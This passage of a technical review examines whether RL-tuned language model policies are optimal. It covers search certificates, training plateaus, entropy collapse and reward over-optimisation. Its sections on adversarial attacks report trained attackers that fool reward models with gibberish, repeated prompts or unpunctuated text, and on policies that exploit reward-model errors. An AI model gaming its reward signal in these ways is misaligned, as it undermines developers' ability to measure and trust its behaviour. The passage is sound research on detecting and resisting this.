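Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely answers, with scores of 0 and 1, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples rarely include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.0005 for $n=16$ and $\delta$ of one in a million.

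The three-answer example with $\beta=0.2$ shows how reward and objective can move in opposite directions:

| Policy sampled | $n$ | Expected reward | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Reference policy | 4 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Reference policy | 16 | 0.282 | −0.007 |
| Best policy | 1 | 0.583 | 0.193 |
| Best policy | 4 | 0.968 | 0.105 |
| Best policy | 16 | 1.000 | 0.079 |

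Judged by reward alone, the best policy appears to have a lot of room to improve. The reference policy does have a gap, of 0.165. For that policy, best-of-4 proves that a better policy exists, but best-of-16 does not, because it moves so far from the reference policy that the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

To test a tuned policy $\pi$ under the regularised objective, we can use the adjusted reward $R_\pi$, which subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. Replacing $\pi$ with another policy $\pi'$ changes the objective by

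$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[R_\pi(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R_\pi(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi).$$

The tuned policy is therefore not optimal if best-of-16 raises the average adjusted reward by more than $1.84\beta$, and any excess is a lower bound on the policy's gap from the optimum. Selecting the answers by adjusted reward makes sense too. At the exact optimum all adjusted rewards are equal, so this selection gains nothing.

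### Tree search with PPO's own value network

Best-of-n can choose only between finished answers. A search that evaluates unfinished answers can abandon a bad start early. PPO already trains a network to do this evaluation, called the critic, but developers usually discard it after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used the critic to guide Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search used by the Go program AlphaGo.

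Before writing each token, the search ran 50 simulations. Each simulation followed a path down a tree of possible continuations, favouring tokens that had high probability under the policy, had led to high values, or had rarely been tried in earlier simulations. When it reached a new text, the critic estimated that text's value, and the search updated the average values along the path. The search was more likely to write tokens that the simulations had visited more often.

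In one task, GPT-2 Large had to continue negative passages in a positive tone. It had been tuned with PPO, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
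| Best-of-n, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Tree search | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO with nine times more steps added | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| The longer PPO run with tree search | 96.2% | 3.82 |

The original policy was clearly far from optimal for the raw reward. The longer training run is the stronger evidence for this, because it shows that the same network could do much better without any search. Search could still improve on the policy from that run.

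It is less clear whether the regularised objective also rose. When the search compared tokens, it subtracted the same KL penalty used in training, with $\beta=0.15$, but Liu and colleagues reported sentiment, fluency and diversity and did not report the penalised total.

Human judges confirmed the gain in sentiment, rating the search's continuation more positive in 49 percent of comparisons and the policy's in 27 percent. They also found the search's text more fluent, though somewhat less relevant to the passage. When the task was to turn positive passages negative, judges again preferred the search's text on sentiment, by 47 to 29 percent, but they found the policy's text more fluent, by 44 to 34 percent, and more relevant, by 50 to 30 percent. Search therefore improved the sentiment that the reward measured but sometimes made the text worse in other ways.

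The gain was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot tuned to be helpful and harmless. Tree search raised its average reward from 1.718 to 1.753. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer an answer with that much more reward 50.9 percent of the time. The search did not account for the KL penalty in this task. Human judges gave tree search a win rate 5 percentage points higher than the policy's.

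### Search on a reasoning model

When the reward is based on whether a maths answer is correct, a higher reward is also a real improvement. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with PPO for 2,250 steps, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

They then guided it with a separate value network, which they had trained on 2.5 million solution attempts to predict whether an unfinished solution would lead to a correct answer. The search generated several solutions in parallel. For each one, it sampled two continuations of up to 4,096 tokens, kept the one with the higher predicted value and repeated. It then chose the final answer by a vote across the solutions, weighted by their predicted values.

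On problems from four high-school competitions, the search beat both plain and weighted voting among independent solutions from the same PPO-tuned model. It had no access to the correct answers, so it improved true accuracy using only a learned prediction of it. The KL penalty hardly matters because $\beta$ was 0.0001, so even an extra divergence of 100 would lower the objective by only 0.01, equivalent to one percentage point of accuracy. But the problems came from outside the training set, so the result doesn't directly measure the gap on the training prompts.

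With only a few attempts per problem, the tuned model was competitive with the model from before PPO. But in two of the four competitions, the untuned model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO made the model's solutions less varied, which is another reason to include the reference policy's answers in a search.

### Comparing policies at the same divergence

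If another policy has a higher expected reward than the tuned policy and no larger a divergence from the reference policy, we can show that the tuned policy isn't optimal under the regularised objective without knowing $\beta$. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison on a dialogue task, between search and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning step, and in this case a reward model supplied the preferences.

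In one experiment, a value network guided an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The network was trained first on the untuned model's answers and then on the guided model's. The guided model reached an average reward of 1.75 at a token-level divergence of 0.3, while the reward of the DPO policies levelled off at 1.65. Any of those DPO policies with a divergence of 0.3 or more therefore fell short of the regularised optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the guided model's answers to the untuned model's 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for DPO.

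Search can raise scores much further when divergence isn't limited. A beam search that repeatedly kept the continuations with the highest predicted values raised the average score of an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 7.67 to 20.42. This shows that much higher raw scores were available among text that the model was already fairly likely to write. The result isn't evidence that tuning failed, because Meta had not tuned that model against this reward model.

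### When more search makes answers worse

A DPO policy can also guide a search itself. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search to find high-probability summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model tuned with DPO. The policy that maximises the regularised objective gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest sum of reward and $\beta$ times its log-probability under the reference policy. Always choosing that answer would not maximise the objective, because variety in the answers also raises it. So beam search could find better summaries even if the policy were exactly optimal for its training objective.

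When the search kept five candidate texts at each step (five beams), the win rate against human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 percent, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the reward the policy had learned from the comparisons. A stronger search can therefore find worse answers even when it is better at showing that the policy is not optimal.

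### Searching for text that fools the reward model

Other researchers have searched for bad text with high scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. They took the disagreement as a sign that the first reward model was wrong.

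They attacked three of the leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer to an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. With human judges, the success rates were 100, 83 and 79 percent. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

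These answers show errors in the reward models, but they don't always show that a tuned policy is suboptimal. The attacker only had to exceed an untuned model's average score, and a well-tuned policy might score higher than the attacker's answers.

Tuning a policy for too long rarely uncovered such errors. In a simulation where a large reward model stood in for human judgement, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 1.3 percent of its attacks met a strict standard of scoring above average with the reward model under attack and very low with the simulated judge. The dedicated attacker succeeded on every test prompt.

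Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found text with far higher scores. They trained a language model, the attacker, with GRPO and no KL penalty, using only the reward model's scores. A language model normally writes readable text, which limits where it can search, so the researchers fixed a random permutation of the vocabulary and replaced every token the attacker wrote with its counterpart before scoring. The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

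| Text | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| 2,048 random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Attacker after training | 43.78 | 100% |

The winning texts were meaningless strings of repeated code fragments and words from several languages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 26.3 points means fewer than one person in a hundred billion would prefer GPT-5's answer. The method also worked on a reward model built from Qwen3, where 93 percent of the attacker's texts outscored GPT-5's answers.

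Any policy that scores lower than these texts on the same prompts is not optimal for the raw objective. The lower score does not show whether the policy could give better answers in any useful sense.

These texts may not count as better answers under the regularised objective. Suppose a policy always wrote the same one, and it was 2,048 tokens long. At $\beta=0.01$, the KL penalty would cancel the lead of 26.3 points unless the reference policy gave each token a probability of at least 0.28 on average. That is implausible for most gibberish, although a language model may give a repeated fragment high probability. If $\beta$ were much smaller, or zero, the penalty would no longer rule out such text.

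### What a failed search shows

Suppose we draw $n$ independent answers to a prompt and none scores above some threshold. If each answer has probability $q$ of beating the threshold, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^n$, which drops below 5 percent once $q$ exceeds about $3/n$. So we can be 95 percent confident that $q$ is below about $3/n$. For a thousand answers, this bound is about 0.3 percent.

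The bound helps predict what users will see. If 3,000 samples contain no answer above the threshold, then with the same confidence a user who draws 16 has at most a 1.6 percent chance of getting one. But the bound limits only how often this sampler finds a better answer, and better answers may exist even if it rarely finds them. In the table above, none of 800 random texts beat GPT-5's answer, so random text does so less than 0.4 percent of the time on average over those prompts. Yet the trained attacker found a winning text in all 800 of its attempts.

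With a KL penalty, a failed search can nevertheless give a certificate if the reward has a known maximum $r_{\max}$. Suppose none of $n$ answers from the reference policy scores above $\tau$. With 95 percent confidence,

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;\le\;\beta\log\Big(e^{\tau/\beta}+\frac{3}{n}\,e^{r_{\max}/\beta}\Big).$$

The first term covers answers that score at most $\tau$, and the second assumes that the rarer answers scoring above $\tau$ all get the maximum score. With $\tau=0.5$, $r_{\max}=1$ and a thousand samples, no policy can achieve more than 0.54 on the regularised objective at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.01$ the bound is 0.94, which rules out very little.

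The $3/n$ bound requires independent samples from a fixed distribution. A tree search or an attacker in training changes what it tries based on earlier results, so the bound doesn't apply when it fails to find a better answer. Sampling from the final attacker after training can give a bound, but only for that attacker. A search may also fail because its method is weak, even if better answers exist. In the sentiment task, using the critic to choose among finished answers gave no improvement, but tree search with the same critic raised the success rate by 34 percentage points.

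A search can also generate a better answer without selecting it. Before PPO, the DeepSeek model produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts for 64 percent of the competition problems, but weighted voting among 256 solutions gave the right answer for only 43 percent.

Bukharin and colleagues added their adversarial examples to the reward model's training data and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The retrained reward model was harder to exploit, and policies tuned against it could train for longer before their quality fell. But they acknowledge that the attack can miss bad answers that both reward models score highly, because it searches for disagreement between the two.

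The success of a search can depend on the length of the texts. In a variant of the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues scored shortened versions of the winning texts. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about 7 points, well below GPT-5's answers, but all 2,048 tokens averaged above 30. Nobody could have told from the shorter versions' scores that the last 256 tokens would add more than 20 points.

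## Does a plateau in training mean that the optimum has been reached?

Developers often stop reward tuning when the reward curve goes flat, without searching for better answers. The curve would be flat at an optimum, but also if the model had stopped sampling new answers, if the updates were too large or too small, or if some other part of the training recipe limited the reward. Developers can look for the cause by changing one part of the recipe at the plateau and checking whether the reward starts rising again.

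Most of the relevant experiments use maths and programming tasks, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. A learned reward model gives graded scores with no known maximum, so some of the findings don't apply to models tuned against one.

Test performance can also level off while training is still improving its own objective. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, its success rate on separate test problems levelled off near 72 percent, but its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69 to 77 percent. The same could happen with a learned reward model.

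### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate $R$ as a function of the computing time $C$ spent on training:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting level, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computing time needed to make half of the gain, and $B$ the steepness. They measured success on 1,000 maths problems held out from the training set. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the next 50,000. Its steepness was 1.7, so late in training each doubling of computing time removes about 70 percent of the remaining distance to the ceiling, and the curve soon looks flat.

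But the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and higher precision reduces this mismatch. The reward, the problems and the number of weights were the same, so a run that levelled off at 0.52 would have been well short of what the network could do. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling, although a higher length limit enlarges the class of policies as well.

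Undoing the precision fix in the team's final recipe made little difference to the same model's ceiling. Most other single changes also moved the ceiling by no more than 0.02, the margin of error. Several recipes reaching the same ceiling is better evidence of a real limit than one run levelling off, but these recipes shared most of their components.

The ceiling estimated from a curve that is still rising also depends on the formula fitted to it. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the long run and got a ceiling of 1.0 or 0.74, depending on how much of the early training they left out. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a logarithmic one, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and on maths both predicted reliably up to about twice the computing time used for the fit. According to the paper, the S-curve usually levels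 off only long after the point where most training runs end.

Precision errors can distort updates whatever the source of the reward, so the warning about recipes also applies to learned reward models. But when a checker gives the reward, a ceiling of 0.645 is at most 0.355 below the best possible score of 1, while a learned reward model sets no limit on that gap.

### When the model stops exploring

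A common explanation for a plateau is that the model no longer writes varied answers. The usual measure of variety is entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the tokens the policy writes. Entropy is zero if the policy always chooses the same token in a given context.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy $H$ and test performance $R$ closely followed

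$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. As entropy falls to zero, performance approaches a ceiling of $b-a$. The experiments covered eleven models from four families and used no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall by 73 percent while the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain. The formula fits this pattern. If entropy starts at 0.6, for example, losing 73 percent of it produces 79 percent of the possible gain.

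Entropy falls because most successful tokens were already likely, and training makes them more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which the model explores less, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces an even narrower set of answers.

Low entropy alone doesn't show whether a policy has reached an optimum or just lost exploration, because the best policy for the raw objective can be deterministic. In the two-letter model, the policies that always write aa and always write bb both have zero entropy, but the first earns 0.5 and the second 1. Entropy can also change when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on random rewards, under which every policy is equally good, and found that PPO's clipping limits still moved its entropy.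 In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0 percent on a maths test when trained with a method that drove entropy almost to zero early in training, compared with 77.2 percent for the best method.

Interventions give better evidence. Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the small share of tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy. Their better method kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did at its plateau. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO had therefore not reached either model's limit on these benchmarks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, also report longer-lasting gains when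 entropy follows a schedule set in advance.

Entropy control doesn't always prevent a plateau. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested Cui and colleagues' other method on a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000. Answers reached the length limit, and nearly all of them failed. Because the answers earned the same reward, there was almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy plateaued near zero.

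The feedback loop requires only that some answers score higher than others, so it can also occur with a learned reward model. With a KL penalty, though, entropy near zero is evidence against optimality, unless the reference policy was itself nearly deterministic or $\beta$ is tiny. In the earlier three-answer example, the best regularised policy gives each answer with positive probability and has an entropy of 0.91. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer has zero entropy, and its objective is only 0.079, compared with the best value of 0.193.

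### Plateaus that ended

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 answers per prompt. Further training with 16 answers lowered its maths scores, but with 512 answers they rose again. The paper's explanation is that an update can accidentally make a correct answer less likely if that answer was not sampled. An answer with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 85 percent of groups of 16, but from only 0.6 percent of groups of 512.

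BroRL's experiment doesn't prove that lost exploration caused the plateau, because more answers per prompt also make the gradient estimate less noisy. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of answers fixed, and the training curves barely changed. At that scale, the total seems to matter more than the number per prompt. One could test BroRL's explanation by spreading the same total number of answers over more prompts.

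Noise can stop progress even on a problem with a single stationary point. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* by minimising the squared distance from a point in 50 dimensions with noisy gradients. At their noise level, a search with a step size of 0.1 keeps fluctuating at a typical distance of 0.5 from the minimum. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers that distance to 0.15.

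The same behaviour appeared when PPO controlled 512 simulated robot bodies. Performance levelled off while the gradients and the changes in the policy stayed large. Making the policy move less between rounds of data collection restarted learning at once, and allowing larger moves again brought performance back down to the old plateau. This is strong evidence about the cause, because changing the size of the moves both removed the plateau and brought it back. Nothing in the mechanism is specific to robots, so it could affect language models too, with either kind of reward. But large gradients would be a less useful warning sign for language models, since the gradient norms that developers log seem to be mostly noise.

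Training can also plateau because the steps are too small. Many training schedules gradually reduce the learning rate to zero, which flattens the reward curve whether or not the model has reached an optimum. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traced a plateau to such a schedule. When training continued from the same weights for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy rose again. Most of the improvement came from putting answers inside the required tags, which the model did 11 percent of the time before and 98 percent after.

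With a KL penalty, a plateau can end because the objective has changed. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight stages. Extending the first stage led to a sharp drop in programming scores. The team then replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy and cleared the running averages that the optimiser uses to set its steps. Scores rose again with the other settings unchanged. A later plateau ended after the team did more of these resets and doubled the number of answers per prompt.

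Even an optimal policy can improve after such a reset, so this experiment doesn't show that the policy was suboptimal under the old objective. It also can't separate the effect of the new reference policy from the effect of clearing the optimiser. A test of a plateau under a learned reward should keep the reference policy and $\beta$ fixed.

### Giving the base model many attempts

Comparing a tuned model with the model it started from can sometimes show that training plateaued below the optimum. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They trained a Qwen model on 2,000 maths problems with each of six algorithms and no KL penalty. During training, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems, but pass@256 fell.

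On test problems from the same source, every tuned model's single-attempt success rate was at least 42.6 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. A policy that always answered those problems correctly would score at least that much higher than any of the tuned models. The tuned policies were thus far from the best conceivable policy, though this network might be unable to pick out the right answers without a checker.

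Lucky guesses explain part of the base model's success. If an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses include it 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In one dataset, 24 of 25 of these problems had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning.

The fall in pass@256 doesn't show that training moved away from its own optimum, because average success can rise at the same time. Suppose training lowers the chance of solving one problem from 1 to 0.1 percent and raises the chance of solving another from 50 to 60 percent. Average success across the two rises by 4.6 percentage points, but the first problem's pass@256 falls from 92 to 23 percent. A group of eight samples then has less than a 1 percent chance of containing a correct answer to the first problem, which makes it harder for later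 training to recover such answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses come mainly from problems like this, where the base model is rarely right.

Lower entropy was only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues made the tuned model sample more randomly to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They concluded that current methods don't take a model beyond what its base model can already do. Chen and colleagues disagree. They found that after standard training, a model could solve some problems that its base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it could no longer solve a larger number of others. But the base model may still have been able to solve the problems it failed, because 256 failures only show with 95 percent confidence that its chance of success on each attempt was below about 1.2 percent.

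Their intervention is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's. On a set of competition problems, their final method scored 63.3 percent at pass@256, compared with 53.3 for the base model and 46.7 for GRPO. GRPO was still slightly better on a single attempt, with 10.8 percent against their method's 9.9.

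*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training on solvable problems can make harder ones solvable. If a solution needs 20 correct steps and each succeeds 60 percent of the time, the model finds it about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 80 percent, the model finds it about once in 87 attempts. The base model's pass@256 is therefore not an upper limit on what training can achieve, and progress on some problems can end a plateau on others.

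These comparisons work poorly with learned reward models. If the best of 256 base-model answers scores higher than the tuned model's average, the difference may only reflect an error in the reward model. With a KL penalty, even the optimal policy's best answers score higher than its average.

### Restarts and other ways to change the weights

Repeating a run with a different random seed shows whether the plateau depends on luck. Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe three times, and the fitted ceilings differed by at most 0.015 from their typical value. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the plateau, but all three runs could have stalled for the same reason. In the two-letter model, for example, nearly every run that starts with a 99 percent chance of writing "a" will end up writing "aa".

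Evolution strategies change the weights without computing a gradient from individual tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the method. It creates many copies of the model, adds a different random vector $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and scores every copy. With $z_i$ for the standardised scores and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

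*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses evolution strategies to tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters, and reports better results than established reinforcement learning implementations. If one method reaches a higher reward than another with the same network, prompts and reward function, the lower-scoring method's plateau was not the optimum. The same comparison works with a learned reward if both methods subtract the same KL penalty.

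One can also add random vectors to the weights once and check whether any of the changed models scores higher. Gan and Isola (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models in *Neural Thickets* and found that the share of random changes that improved performance on a given task grew with model size. They also kept the 50 best of several thousand changed models and combined their answers by vote, which mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same amount of training compute. The 50 models together are not a single policy, but training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on their answers raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 58.8 to 74.9 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the vote.

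The original models were therefore far from optimal for GSM8K accuracy. They aren't examples of a false plateau, though, because nobody had tuned them on this reward until it stopped rising. Part of the gain was also superficial. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the group got an additional 19.0 percent of the test problems right by fixing the format of correct answers, and another 12.3 percent by solving problems the original had got wrong. Changes that helped one task often hurt others, so a model that is easy to improve on each task separately can still be hard to improve on their average.

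### Why random directions are a weak test

A failed random search is very weak evidence that a network with ten billion weights is at a local optimum. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.00001 for this network. The best of a thousand random directions reaches only about 0.00003. The chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.01 is roughly $e^{-d\,(0.01)^2/2}$, or about $10^{-217{,}000}$.

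Suppose a model has ten billion parameters, the gradient is zero, and the reward curves upward with strength 1 in one direction and downward with strength one-millionth in each of the others. The model is not at a local optimum, because moving along the first direction would raise the reward. But a random change moves the model a little in every direction, and the small losses together outweigh the single gain by a factor of about 10,000. Almost every random change would therefore lower the reward.

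Gan and Isola cite evidence that only a small number of directions in real networks have much effect on the reward, which seems to be why their random searches can succeed. If the other directions are nearly neutral, a random change tests the important ones about as well as it would in a much smaller network. For small models, the same searches found few improvements or none, and Gan and Isola say that gradient descent or another structured method is needed there. If a thousand random changes of a given size all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of changes of that size help, but some change may still help.

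A changed model that scores higher than the original needs a second test, because the best of many scores can be high by luck. If 300 changed models all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and each is tested on 500 independently drawn problems, the best will score about 85 percent. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) guarded against this by sampling 300 changes per model, keeping the 20 that scored highest, and testing those on new GSM8K problems. For 12 of the 18 models, at least one of the 20 changes was still an improvement, but on average only a fifth of the 20 were.

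An improvement that survives such a test proves that the original weights were not the best for that score. It doesn't prove that they weren't a local optimum, because the change in the weights may be large. Gan and Isola added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight, which moves a 3-billion-parameter model a distance of about 270. In the two-letter network with a single weight, always writing a is a local optimum with a reward of 0.5, even though jumping to always writing b raises the reward to 1. Refuting local optimality would require finding improvements at ever smaller distances from the original weights.

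Testing with random changes also works for a learned reward model, because the reward model only has to score the answers. If training uses a KL penalty, the test has to compare values of the full regularised objective.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most informative experiment is to continue training two copies of the model from the plateau, one with the old settings and one with a single change. Both use the same prompts, reward and KL penalty.

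| Change | What a renewed rise would indicate | What could still explain a flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller policy changes per update | The steps were too large for the noise | Lost exploration, recipe limits or an optimum |
| A higher learning rate, after it has decayed | The steps had become too small | Lost exploration, recipe limits or an optimum |
| More answers per prompt | Lost exploration or too much noise | Good answers too rare even for the larger sample, recipe limits or an optimum |
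| More prompts, with the same number of answers each | Too much noise | Lost exploration, recipe limits or an optimum |
| Higher numerical precision | A limit of the recipe | Any other cause |
| Restart with a new seed | Bad luck in the first run | Any cause that the runs share |
| Random changes to the weights | Better weights exist at that distance | Almost anything, including a rare direction that improves the reward |

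If the reward rises again after any change in the table, the plateau was not the optimum for this network. If it stays flat, that rules out only the cause that the change would have fixed, and only if the change was large enough. Even if the reward stays flat after every change, the model may still be stuck at a local optimum, such as always writing aa, from which it would not reliably find bb under any of these changes.

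## Would a policy that is optimal under the reward model be a good one?

A proof that training had reached the best possible policy would show only that no other policy scores higher under the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores three of the two-letter model's answers correctly but mistakenly gives bb a score of 1, when its true value to readers is −1. The policy that always writes bb is then optimal under the reward model but the worst possible policy for readers. Readers would much prefer a policy stuck at always writing aa, even though it gets only half the achievable score. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation when further gains in the score make the answers worse.

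### How selection favours overrated answers

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more likely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If the score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

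$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, on average only half of a lead in score reflects better quality. When quality has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is about 2.5 above the mean in score but only about 1.25 above it in quality.

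Errors like these waste effort, but quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

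Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every true score makes all the scores wrong but doesn't change their ranking. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which more search can make quality rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on the errors.

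### The gold-model experiment

Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies.

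The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, whose gold score counts as zero. The gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(u-v\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(u-v\log d),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d=u/2v$ and returns to zero at $d=u/v$. So if best-of-n sampling goes to four times the divergence of its best policy, the whole gain is gone. For PPO the corresponding factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The team chose the best-of-n formula using $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

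Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

The problem occurs even without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores.

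### Recent measurements

The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied policies trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. For a policy trained on medical questions, its gold score on a benchmark outside the training data peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

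In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models to judge which of two new stories was better. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. In one run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer stories from the policy at its peak about 85 percent of the time. But the gold judge agreed with only 79 percent of held-out Reddit votes, so some of the fall could reflect its errors.

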